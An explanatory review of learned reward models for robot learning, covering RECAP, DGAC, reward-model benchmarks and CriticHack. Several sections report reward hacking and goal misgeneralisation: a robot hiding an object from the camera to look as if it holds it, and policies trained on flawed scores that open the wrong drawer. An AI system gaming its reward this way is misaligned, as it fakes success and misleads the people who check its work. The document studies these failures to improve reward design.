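VLAC and eVTA₀ used learned scores to improve policies that could already do a task some of the time. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to longer jobs, such as making espresso and folding laundry. Its system, π\*0.6, is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a VLM extended to output robot actions. The training method, RECAP, starts with imitation and then lets the robot practise. A learned value function sorts the recorded actions into better and worse, and the policy learns from both, with each action labelled as one or the other.

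### The steps of RECAP

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe the method as follows:

1. Pretrain a value function and a policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task.
3. Run the policy on that task. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
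4. Fine-tune the value function on all the data for the task so far.
5. Use the value function to label each recorded action as positive or negative.
6. Fine-tune the policy on the same data, with the label as an extra input.

Steps 3 to 6 can repeat. In each round, both networks start again from their pretrained versions, which helped to stop them drifting.

The reward is simple enough to suit almost any task. Each step earns −1, except the last, which earns 0 if the attempt succeeds and a large negative constant if it fails. The return from any point in a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps left.

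The value function starts from a small VLM. Given the robot's current observation and the instruction, it predicts a probability distribution over 201 possible returns, scaled to lie between −1 and 0. Its training target is the return from that point to the end of the attempt. Like eVTA₀, the value function needs new data as the policy improves.

### How a bad grasp gets its label

The advantage of an action is the difference between how well things went after it and how well the value function expected them to go. Over N steps, it is

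A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

where n in the subscripts is the same N. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), the company's announcement, gives the example of a robot that picks up a portafilter, the handled basket that holds ground coffee, at the wrong angle. The robot later struggles to fit it into the espresso machine. The trouble appears during the insertion, but the mistake was the grasp.

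Suppose a value of −1 stands for 10,000 steps, or 200 seconds at 50 commands a second, and the system compares values ten seconds apart. The rewards in between add up to −0.05. With a threshold of 0, some invented values would give these labels:

| Action | Value before | Value ten seconds later | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good grasp | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.02 | Positive |
| Bad grasp | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.25 | Negative |
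| Careful insertion after the bad grasp | −0.60 | −0.54 | +0.01 | Positive |

The value of −0.60 could mean a 38% chance of failure, which counts as −1, and a 62% chance of success after another 70 seconds of work. The insertion in the last row gets a positive label even if the attempt later fails, because the arm did slightly better than the value function predicted after such a poor grasp. Cloning only successful attempts would discard the insertion if the attempt failed.

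The label doesn't record the size of the advantage, so a disastrous grasp and a slightly slow one both count as negative. Each task has its own threshold for a positive label. An operator's corrections always count as positive, whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts correct well, though they note that the quality of corrections varies.

### From labels to better behaviour

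The label enters the policy's prompt as the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Training minimises

L = −log π(a | o, z) − α log π(a | label, o, z)

where z is the instruction and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term is ordinary cloning, and the second teaches the policy how positive actions differ from negative ones. When the robot works, its prompt always contains the positive label.

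Suppose the recorded grasps are straight 60% of the time and tilted 40% of the time, and that 80% of straight grasps and 20% of tilted ones have positive labels. Straight grasps then make up 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or 86%, of the positive ones, so a policy with the positive label should grasp straight 86% of the time. A stronger version raises the effect of the label to a power β:

π_new(a) ∝ π(a | o, z) × [π(a | positive, o, z) / π(a | o, z)]^β

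This gives the same 86% with β = 1 and 96% with β = 2. Amin and colleagues use β = 1 by default because large values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

This method can only favour behaviour that the data already contain. If no recorded grasp is straight, the label can't produce one. New behaviour must come from randomness in the policy or an operator's corrections. Amin and colleagues describe this exploration as a weakness of the method.

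They also trained policies on the same data with two other algorithms. Cloning with more weight on high-advantage actions produced a policy that had a reasonable success rate but worked slowly. PPO, a common RL algorithm, stayed stable only with very small updates. Neither algorithm did much better at folding T-shirts and shorts than the policy it was meant to improve.

### What practice added to imitation

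The main measure was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, which increases with both speed and reliability. The table compares the final policies with the same policies after fine-tuning on demonstrations but before practice.

| Task | Time limit | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput rose by half; success was already high |
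| Fold varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled; failures fell by about half |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled; failures fell by about half |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Throughput doubled after two rounds |

Success rates reached about 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. Box assembly got slower after one round of practice, then improved. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

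Physical Intelligence claims in its announcement that the success rate for espresso also more than doubled. If so, failures fell from over half of attempts to under a tenth, a much larger drop than the halving reported in the paper. The doubling of throughput is the safer figure because it appears in both accounts.

As in the HIL-SERL comparison, human corrections may explain part of the gain, but two experiments used no corrections. In one, with T-shirts and shorts, throughput still rose by half after two rounds of 300 attempts each. In the other, the policy often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. This is good evidence that a robot can remove a specific fault by judging its own attempts, at least when people label the outcomes.

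The starting policy had already been pretrained with advantage labels, so it wasn't purely imitative either. Amin and colleagues found that this pretraining beat ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations, so the total gain over imitation alone is probably larger than the gain from practice.

### What RECAP needs besides video and language

RECAP's value function resembles Robometer in that it takes images and an instruction. But RECAP also needs the robot's own attempts, a person's judgment of each attempt and the motor commands the robot sent, because its policy learns by cloning labelled actions. People also have to reset the scene.

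RECAP takes its reward from a person's judgment of success or failure and the time taken, rather than learning it. The learned value function only estimates how much of that reward is still to come. This should make reward hacking harder. If the policy finds a situation that the value function overrates, such as a cup hidden behind the gripper, people will mark those attempts as failures and the next round of training will lower the estimate. The estimate would stay too high if the situation also fooled the people judging the attempts.

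Physical Intelligence's later work still relies on people to judge success. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) freezes a VLA policy and compresses its internal representation into a short list of numbers. Two small networks use this list to learn how to adjust the movements the policy proposes, with a penalty for straying too far from them. The only reward is a person's success label. After at most a few hours of practice, success on a difficult screw-insertion task rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot performed the hardest parts of some tasks up to three times as fast.

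The company's newer general policy, π0.7, learns from the attempts that π\*0.6 made during its RL training. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) label each recording with its length, a human quality grade from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given segment. At run time, the prompt specifies a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. These labels serve much the same purpose as RECAP's advantage label, but they come from human judgments and measured time instead of a value function.

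One π0.7 model matched the separate RL-trained policies on their own tasks and had higher throughput at box building and varied laundry. It did clearly worse without the notes or without the recordings of earlier policies. A general policy can therefore gain the benefits of RL through supervised learning, as long as someone has already run the RL.

In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a process in which developers collect demonstrations, fine-tune a model, test it on the robot and use the failures to choose what to demonstrate next. The process doesn't include an RL step, so developers who follow it improve their robots mainly through more imitation.

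### How hard a policy pushes on the score

In their survey of reward models, Liang and colleagues argue that a score needs to be more accurate when a policy optimises it harder. RECAP optimises its score fairly lightly, since its policy stays close to recorded behaviour and people check every attempt.

Choosing or weighting demonstrations leaves even less room to exploit the score, because the recordings already exist and the policy can't produce new ones. A bad score still wastes good demonstrations or keeps poor ones. *SARM* (2025) presents a reward model for this use on long tasks. The model tracks both the current stage of a task and continuous progress. Stages help when operators work at different speeds. If one person spends a minute flattening a shirt and another ten seconds, elapsed time is a poor measure of how much of the folding is done. Such models have usually needed new annotations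 for each task. *SARM2* (2026) aims to avoid this by sorting movements into 22 general types that many tasks share. It also uses its scores to improve policies from their own attempts.

A robot can also use a score to decide when to ask for human help. Reward-DAgger uses Robometer this way, so an expert doesn't have to watch or label everything the robot does. A score that is too low wastes some of the expert's time, but one that is too high is worse because the robot keeps failing without getting the correction it needs.

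The pressure increases when a system searches for actions with high scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, do this with a method called DGAC:

1. Train three models on videos of people: a policy that predicts wrist and hand movements, a dynamics model that predicts what an action will change, and a value model that estimates how close the scene is to success.
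2. Adapt the dynamics and value models to the robot, using its own successful and failed attempts.
3. Take a failed but recoverable state, propose many possible corrections, and predict the result and value of each.
4. Add the correction with the highest value to the training data, then update the policy with advantage labels, much as in RECAP.

If a gripper ends up beside a drawer handle, DAgger gets the movement back to the handle from an expert, but DGAC would have to propose that movement itself. Picking the highest of many estimates tends to favour overestimates, so errors in either model can put bad corrections into the training data.

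Across seven real tasks on two kinds of robot, DGAC raised the average success rate from 40% to 81% without human corrections. On five of these tasks, it reached 85.3%, compared with 41.3% for behaviour cloning, 61.3% for RECAP without its human corrections, and 76% for RISE, a rival method also run without corrections. The percentages are consistent with 75 trials per method. If that is the number, DGAC succeeded in seven more trials than RISE, which could be due to chance, but its lead over cloning is far too large to be explained that way.

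The same team also started from π0.5, an earlier VLA policy from Physical Intelligence. RECAP without corrections raised its success rate only from 62.7% to 68%, while DGAC raised it to 88%. This suggests corrections matter a good deal to RECAP, although the T-shirt experiment shows they aren't always necessary. DGAC is closer than RECAP to learning from video alone, since its measure of progress starts from human videos. It still needs the robot's own attempts and actions to adapt that measure to a new body.

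A policy optimises the score even more strongly when it practises with the score as its reward. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), by Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, uses an estimate of the steps left in a task. Amin and colleagues compare it with VLAC, since both train VLA policies by RL with estimates of time to completion. A steps-to-go reward equals the drop in the estimate. If the estimate drops from 40 steps to 38, the reward is 2. If the arm then knocks the object away and the estimate rises to 45, the reward is −7. As with TimeRewarder's reward for change, the policy gets nothing for waiting, but it can still get a reward for reaching a camera view that makes the task look nearly finished.

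RL from random movements, as in SOLE-R1, relies on the score most heavily, because the policy has no demonstrated behaviour to stay close to.

### The case for RL in simulation

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder expects a different combination of imitation and RL to win. He argues that robotics will follow the path of language models, which learned first by imitating large amounts of text and then by RL on problems with checkable answers. Imitation alone left those models unreliable, and he sees the same fault in today's robots. He considers it impractical for people to correct a robot on every new task until it is good enough. He would rather copy real scenes into a conventional simulator, train a policy there with RL and move it back to the real robot.

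Simulation would remove several of RECAP's practical difficulties, because resets take no manual work, failures break nothing, and many copies of the robot can practise at once. A reward formula can also use the simulator's exact positions instead of a learned score. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes how the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the policy then worked on the real robot without changes. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) announces that the company has acquired SceniX, which turns real robots and rooms into training simulations. The acquisition is stronger evidence of commercial interest than of the method's effectiveness.

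Lee adds that simulation has worked less well for many tasks other than walking. Touch is especially difficult because a small error in the simulated contact can determine whether a grasp holds. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, trained a policy in simulation to pick up objects and tested it with the real table 6 mm higher. A rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. A flexible gripper raised lifts to 63.3% and cut safety stops to 16.7%, so better hardware can compensate for part of the error, but more than a third of attempts still failed.

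Karol Hausman and Tobias Springenberg of Physical Intelligence take the opposite view to Vedder's, arguing in a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital that RL for robots needs experience from real machines. Their company has a stake in this view, but its results support it. π\*0.6 improved by practising with cloth, cardboard and hot coffee, which are all hard to simulate accurately. Those results don't show whether real practice can spread to thousands of tasks when people have to label and reset each attempt, which is the labour that worries Vedder.

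The evidence for training with imitation first and then RL, as he proposes, is much stronger than the evidence for moving the RL into a simulator. His comparison with language models is also incomplete, because a computer can check the answer to a sum, but someone still has to define "neatly folded" in terms of the simulated cloth or train a model to recognise a neatly folded shirt.

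## Do the scores follow the task? Human judgments and RRM-Bench-1K

A trained policy tests its reward only indirectly. A more direct test is to give several reward models the same recorded attempts and compare their scores with what happened. Two large tests of this kind appeared in 2026. Tian and colleagues compared scores from ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine with human judgments. The survey of 114 methods by Liang and colleagues (not the Robometer team) includes RRM-Bench-1K, a set of videos for testing whether a model can tell real progress from the signs that usually accompany it.

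### How Robo-Dopamine measures progress

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a VLM to judge how far an attempt has moved between two moments. The model receives the instruction, pictures of the start and the goal, and pictures of both moments from up to three cameras. Its output, the hop, lies between −1 and 1. If p and q are the progress levels at the earlier and later moments, the correct hop is

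- (q − p)/(1 − p) if progress has risen
- (q − p)/p if progress has fallen

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 covers half of the remaining task, so the hop is 0.5. A fall from 0.7 to 0.4 loses 43% of what the arm had achieved, so the hop is −0.43. The estimate therefore stays between 0 and 1, even over a long chain of hops.

The progress levels come from demonstrations in which people marked the end of each subtask. Every subtask counts equally, so a slow reach doesn't outweigh a quick insertion. The training data include about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people.

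The model estimates progress from the previous moment, from the start and from the goal picture, then averages the three. An optional check compares the estimates from the start and the goal, which tend to diverge in unfamiliar scenes. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.3, the system gives the new estimate less weight and stays closer to the previous estimate. This should make a sudden, falsely high estimate harder to exploit.

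For RL, Robo-Dopamine adds potential-based shaping to a reward of 1 for finishing the task. But the task counts as finished when the model's own progress estimate reaches 0.95, and shaping can't correct the reward if an unfinished task reaches that threshold.

On eight real tasks, the success rate averaged 95.2% after about 150 attempts, compared with 68% for RL with a success reward alone. People could step in during practice, and the model was adapted beforehand using one demonstration per task. On three of the tasks, the success rate was 85% with this demonstration and 63% without it.

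Tan and colleagues also tested the scores on recordings. On expert videos, the scores closely followed the order of the frames, with an average correlation of about 0.95. The model correctly judged the outcome of 92.8% of 180 real attempts, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5. With one camera instead of several, the model's accuracy fell to 83.9%, the same as GPT-5's.

### Agreement with human judges

Tian and colleagues used attempts from RoboArena, in which people at several laboratories choose a task, run hidden policies on it from similar starting positions and score each attempt from 0 to 100. They selected 723 tasks with two to six attempts each. For every pair of attempts with different human scores, they checked whether each reward model ranked the two attempts in the same order as the people had. Random guessing would match the human order half the time.

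The three models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for tasks that involved picking up and placing objects. Agreement was lower for turning objects and pouring, in the low or mid 60s, and lowest for tool-use tasks such as erasing a whiteboard, at 52% to 62%.

The decline is clear, but the figures may understate what the models can do. Tian and colleagues trained ReWiND only on Open X-Embodiment, without the local demonstrations that mattered most in its developers' tests. They also used Robo-Dopamine without its usual demonstration of the task. To rank attempts, they added up the rewards from all frames, so an attempt that came close early and then failed could rank above one that succeeded late. The study also doesn't report how often two people would agree on the harder tasks, so it's unclear how much better a model could do.

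Two examples show what the models missed. Tian and colleagues' own robot had to use two hands to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. The lid did get closer to the table, so a score that measures only progress could reasonably have risen, but a reward also has to reflect the rest of the instruction. In a RoboArena attempt, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate, while the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

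### Four contrasts

RRM-Bench-1K has 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of real robot. Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part of a task, and a program turned these marks into a progress level over time. Liang and colleagues then grouped videos around four cases in which a score could follow the wrong thing:

| Contrast | Example | What the score should do |
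|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The gripper presses a switch that doesn't flip | Stay below the score for flipping it |
| Wrong object or place | The arm puts a product in the wrong basket | Stay below the score for the right basket |
| Achievement later lost | The arm shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over | Fall when the shelf falls |
| Decisive view hidden | The camera can't see inside a drawer | Become uncertain, or give no verdict |

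They tested 27 evaluators, including 19 versions of specialised reward models and seven general VLMs. They queried the general models in two ways. A paired query shows two frames one second apart and asks whether the later one is closer to the goal. A sequence query shows frames from the whole video and asks for a percentage for each.

### Why following the clock is not enough

The usual test of a progress score is value-order correlation (VOC), the correlation between a model's scores and the order of the frames. Earlier comparisons of GVL, TOPReward and Robometer relied on versions of it. VOC assumes that later frames show more progress, which isn't true if the robot makes a mistake.

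Suppose an arm pulls a drawer most of the way out, lets it slide back and then opens it fully:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct progress | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Clock | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The correct scores have a VOC of 0.69, while scores based only on elapsed time have a VOC of 1. In RRM-Bench-1K, an elapsed-time control also scored 1.000, higher than all the real evaluators.

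Liang and colleagues therefore also tested whether a score moved in the right direction from one second to the next. Of 17,381 changes in the correct progress level, 1,702 were falls. For falls, precision (P) is the share of reported falls that were real, and recall (R) is the share of real falls that the model reported. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. RoboReward 4B had a VOC of 0.807, but its F1 on falls was only 0.072. Its precision was 0.209 and its recall was 0.044, which means it missed more than 95% of the falls. Its five grades are too coarse to reflect most of these changes, and its output stayed the same across about three quarters of them. Again, its developers did not intend it to score unfinished attempts.

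The table compares some of the evaluators. All of them use one camera, and the last two use sequence queries. Flora-Rewarder is a large specialised reward model, and VLAC-Cut is a successor to VLAC, trained on data that include failures and recoveries. The ranking measure is the same as in Robometer's tests and has a maximum of 1.

| Evaluator | VOC | Ranks finished attempts | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|
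| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.182 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | 0.389 | 0.263 | 0.211 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.683 | 0.196 | 0.225 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.271 | 0.240 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
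| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

Robo-Dopamine's VOC of 0.389 is far below the roughly 0.95 its developers reported. Part of the gap may come from how Liang and colleagues ran it, with the same camera view in all three slots and a blank goal image. The videos also differ, since these come from learned policies rather than experts.

### What the scores can do: rank finished attempts

The best models' final scores are good enough for choosing between recordings. In 28 tasks whose attempts ended at different levels of completion, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time. Flora-Rewarder did so 75% of the time and TOPReward 38%, compared with 44% for choosing at random.

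Keeping only the top-scoring tenth of all attempts also worked well. Complete successes made up 100% of that tenth with Robometer, 93% with RoboReward and 87% with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 47% of a random selection. RoboReward can therefore be useful for filtering data even though it misses nearly all falls during an attempt.

Some evaluators often scored failures as high as successes. Liang and colleagues took 34 failed attempts in which the robot moved without effect or broke a constraint, and counted how many scored at least as high as the median complete success on the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 56% for TOPReward and 72% for VLAC 8B.

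### What they can't do: withdraw credit and check the destination

None of the evaluators tracked falls reliably. With a sequence query, GPT-6.1 Sol reported only 24% of falls, though 74% of those it reported were real. With paired queries, it found 36%, but only a third of its reported falls were real. Specialised models often had the opposite problem to RoboReward's, reporting many falls while the robot was making progress.

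Some of this difficulty comes from the labels. About half of the falls mark the end of a failed attempt, when the program removes the credit it gave during the attempt. A model that gave no credit until the object was in place would miss both the rise and the fall, but its score might still be a sensible reward.

Other falls don't depend on this convention, and how often the models detected them depended heavily on the cause. With sequence queries, the general models detected 12% to 39% of the falls that followed a dropped object or a failed release, but at most 6% of those that followed a placement in the wrong location. Robometer detected about a third of the falls after wrong placements, and no specialised model detected more than half. In one video, a robot released a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress.

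Dropping an object looks like a setback whatever the instruction is, but placing it in the wrong basket looks like a success unless the model checks which basket the instruction specifies. The same is true of opening the upper drawer instead of the middle one.

Models did better when the robot undid something it had achieved. Robometer reported 55% of these falls in progress, although it reported a fall for only about 15% of all changes. VLAC-Cut, the best specialised model on falls overall, reported only 15% of these, so doing well on falls in general doesn't ensure doing well on this kind. When a robot knocked over a shelf where it had placed books, the scores from five of nine evaluators fell to almost zero, while VLAC-Cut's score ended higher than before.

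### What they can't do: recognise a poor view

Hiding the decisive part of the scene made nearly every evaluator less accurate. A wrist camera facing the front of a drawer couldn't show a robot placing a bottle opener inside. Claude Opus 5.5 gave this successful attempt a final score of 0.04 from the wrist camera and 1.00 from the front camera.

On 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general models still chose "closer to the goal" for most pairs of frames. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because the prompt allowed only "closer" or "further". With sequence queries, which allowed equal scores, the same models kept their scores almost constant, which is reasonable when the task isn't visible. But the learning algorithm can't use a constant score to distinguish a stalled robot from a misplaced camera, and none of the tested interfaces let a model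 report that the view was insufficient.

More cameras help if the model can combine their views. In a test on 205 clips, using three cameras with paired queries raised GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 on falls from 0.348 to 0.514. All four versions of Robo-Dopamine improved with extra views, though their answers depended on which camera came first.

### FailBench: judging success

Ranking attempts is easier than deciding whether each one succeeded. FailBench tests that decision, and its results show why a benchmark made by a model's own developers can be misleading. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five specialised failure detectors with the general models they were built from, and all five did worse. RoboReward 8B, for example, had a balanced accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.68 for its starting model. Guardian almost matched its starting model overall, but two of the test sources came from Guardian's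 own developers. Without those two, Guardian scored 0.60 and its starting model 0.64.

RoboFAC, another detector, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which about 80% of the attempts were failures. A detector that labelled every attempt a failure would have done about as well. On 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source, RoboFAC labelled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures.

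The general models tended to make the opposite mistake. In one recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma 4 31B wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. In another, the grapes appeared to be in the gripper in one camera view, but two other views clearly showed them on the table. Gemma 4 used the misleading view and reported success. On average, its reasoning was longer for wrong answers than for right ones.

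After looking through some of the errors, Navasardyan and colleagues thought that models usually detected when a robot handled the wrong object but often missed a release in the wrong place, an empty grasp or a slip. They didn't count these cases, but their impression fits RRM-Bench-1K's results on wrong placements.

Combining models helped little. A majority vote of the best three scored 0.78 and cost about three times as much as the best one alone, which scored 0.76.

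### Errors followed by recovery

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues released recordings for testing progress scores on mistakes that a robot later corrects. The robot either turns and pushes parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. Wang and colleagues compare the scores with targets that fall during a mistake, because VOC would penalise a model for correctly lowering its score.

Within each stage of the task, the target progress rises steadily. During a mistake, it falls no faster than it had been rising, then climbs again towards the end of the stage. A typical mistake with a bottle lasts about 55 frames, or just under two seconds, so if progress had been rising by 0.002 per frame, the target falls by at most 0.11. The size of the fall is therefore a convention, and a robot that drops a bottle may have lost much more progress than the target shows.

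Their own model, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier frames and predicts how likely each progress level is. If the current image could belong to a stage at 0.3 or one at 0.7, an average of 0.5 would fit neither. REMORA instead chooses the plausible level closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this gave an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.060 when using the median of the same predictions.

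SARM, trained on the same targets, had an average error of 0.035. REMORA's scores were smoother, but SARM's put the frames in a slightly better order. Mistakes have little effect on these averages because they take up only about 3% of the labelled bottle frames. In the parcel test, only one of 196 recordings contains a mistake. The dataset's real mistakes are more useful for training than these averages are for measuring how well a model detects mistakes.

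### Is failure data the remedy?

Tian and colleagues argue that reward models give scores that are too high because they were trained on too few real failures. Producing failures takes robot time and can damage equipment, and teams that train by imitation usually discard the recordings. Tian and colleagues want laboratories and companies to release them, along with human judgments of what went wrong.

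To test the idea, Tian and colleagues added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, with GPT-5 as the VLM. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding images of real failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. For pouring and tool use, the model also needed a score for each frame of a failed attempt, and agreement then rose by about 10%. Nobody had scored those frames by hand, so the researchers asked GVL for ten sets of scores and kept one that ranked a pair of attempts the same way the human judge had.

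This shows that a few relevant failures can help, but the descriptions and human preferences came from the same tasks the model was tested on. A large collection of failures from other tasks might help less. Robometer is better evidence, because it ranked attempts better after training on real failures. But FailBench shows that training on a narrow set of failures can make a model worse at recognising others.

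Tian and colleagues consider the objection that VLMs have already seen many accidents and failures online. They reply that such examples rarely show which robot behaviour people would reject. This reply is now only partly convincing. General models still misjudge many attempts, but the best ones beat specialised reward models at both ranking attempts and detecting falls in RRM-Bench-1K. Better general models may therefore provide some of the benefit that Tian and colleagues expect from failure data.

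Cameras can't measure force or touch, which might explain the models' errors. Tian and colleagues argue that people can judge the same behaviour without those signals. That is true of a lid hitting a bowl, but not of every task. Models did badly on FailBench's assembly tasks, where success depends on contact. Some of the original recordings include force or sound, but the test didn't use them, so we can't tell how much of the problem is due to missing information.

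There is a strong argument against the proposal to estimate the reward model's uncertainty instead of collecting failures. Suppose a team uses only successful attempts to set a threshold that 95% of them pass. Without testing some failures, the team can't tell whether 5% or 60% of failures would pass too. Uncertainty estimates can still help before anyone has tested them on failures, as they did when RARM withheld rewards for weak matches.

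Finally, designers could write rewards as rules that a computer can check. For example, a rule in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions that change over time, could require the middle drawer to eventually open by 54 mm and a nearby cup to stay upright throughout. Tian and colleagues reply that such rules have been hard to extend to the variety of ordinary rooms, though they might work alongside learned models. Something still has to measure the drawer and the cup, and this same difficulty led to learned rewards.

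## What a policy does to an imperfect reward: the CriticHack experiments

Unlike recorded attempts, a policy in training changes in response to the scores a reward model gives it, so a mistake that starts in one attempt in seven can spread to one in four. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues published CriticHack, a set of experiments that measured this effect on a robot told to open the middle drawer.

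### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

A trained robot may open the wrong drawer because its reward is misspecified, meaning that the reward formula or model gives high scores to something the designers didn't want. Reward hacking happens when training leads a policy to exploit such an error. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a definition from Joar Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if one policy can earn more of it than another while doing worse at the true task. Suppose the task is to open the middle drawer, but the reward model gives 1 for any open drawer. A policy that opens the middle drawer half the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.5 on average. A policy that opens the middle drawer 40% of the time and the upper one 40% of the time earns 0.8.

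Goal misgeneralisation can produce the same behaviour even with a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a system keeping its abilities but pursuing an unintended goal in a new situation, even though all its training feedback was correct. In the paper's main example, an agent in a simulated world earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, and learned during training to follow an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, steering skilfully around obstacles while its reward fell. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of ability.

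Even if a sensor on the middle drawer supplied a completely accurate reward, the policy might learn the wrong goal. If the upper drawer is partly open in every practice attempt, the policy may learn to open the highest closed drawer rather than the middle one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares this kind of error with the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning.

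It matters whether the goal or the reward is wrong, because the remedies differ. More varied training can correct a wrong goal. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after all the monsters had gone, while an agent trained on longer episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved correctly. If the reward is wrong, further training can make the behaviour worse.

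OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example of reward hacking by a simulated robot, which learned from people's choices between pairs of video clips. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that the people comparing the clips saw the scene from a single angle. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

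### Why a small average error is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy trained on a reward model with low training error can still have high regret, meaning that it earns much less true reward than the best possible policy.

Training error is an average over the attempts in the training data, so a rare kind of attempt hardly affects it. Optimising a policy can then make that kind of attempt common. Suppose the gripper hides the drawer in one training attempt in 1,000, and the reward model scores that attempt 1 instead of 0. If every other score is right, the average error is only 0.001. A policy that learns to hide the drawer every time will get a perfect score without opening the drawer.

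*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same process in language models. The reward model learns from the starting policy's outputs but has to score outputs that grow less like them as the policy changes. The paper's method retrains the reward model during RL, giving more weight to examples that the current policy is likely to produce. Reweighting can't supply examples of behaviour missing from the data.

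Accurate ranking isn't enough either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that ranking accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A model that scores every success 0.51 and every failure 0.50 ranks them perfectly but gives RL a very weak signal to learn from. In CriticHack, the distances between scores largely determine what the policy learns.

### Training a policy to open the middle drawer

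Luo and colleagues use the simulator's exact measurements to sort each attempt into one of three outcomes. An attempt is a success if it opens the middle drawer by the required 54 mm. It is a wrong-object failure if it misses that target and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. All remaining attempts count as "other failures".

The main experiment started with a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it by RL for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. At the end of each attempt, the reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success. For comparison, they trained the same policy with the same algorithm on true completion, the distance the middle drawer had opened as a fraction of 54 mm. They tested every policy from the same 512 starting conditions, with these results:

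| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's own recipe for RL | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs. Three more runs with each reward, on a second machine, gave a similar result, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Because only the reward differed, this is strong evidence that the reward caused the extra wrong-object failures.

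Even the gain in success overstates the improvement, because some successful attempts also opened the upper drawer. Over all eight Robometer runs, success rose by about 10 points, and half of this increase came from attempts that opened both drawers. With the true reward, success rose by 14.5 points, and about three quarters of this increase came from attempts that opened only the middle drawer.

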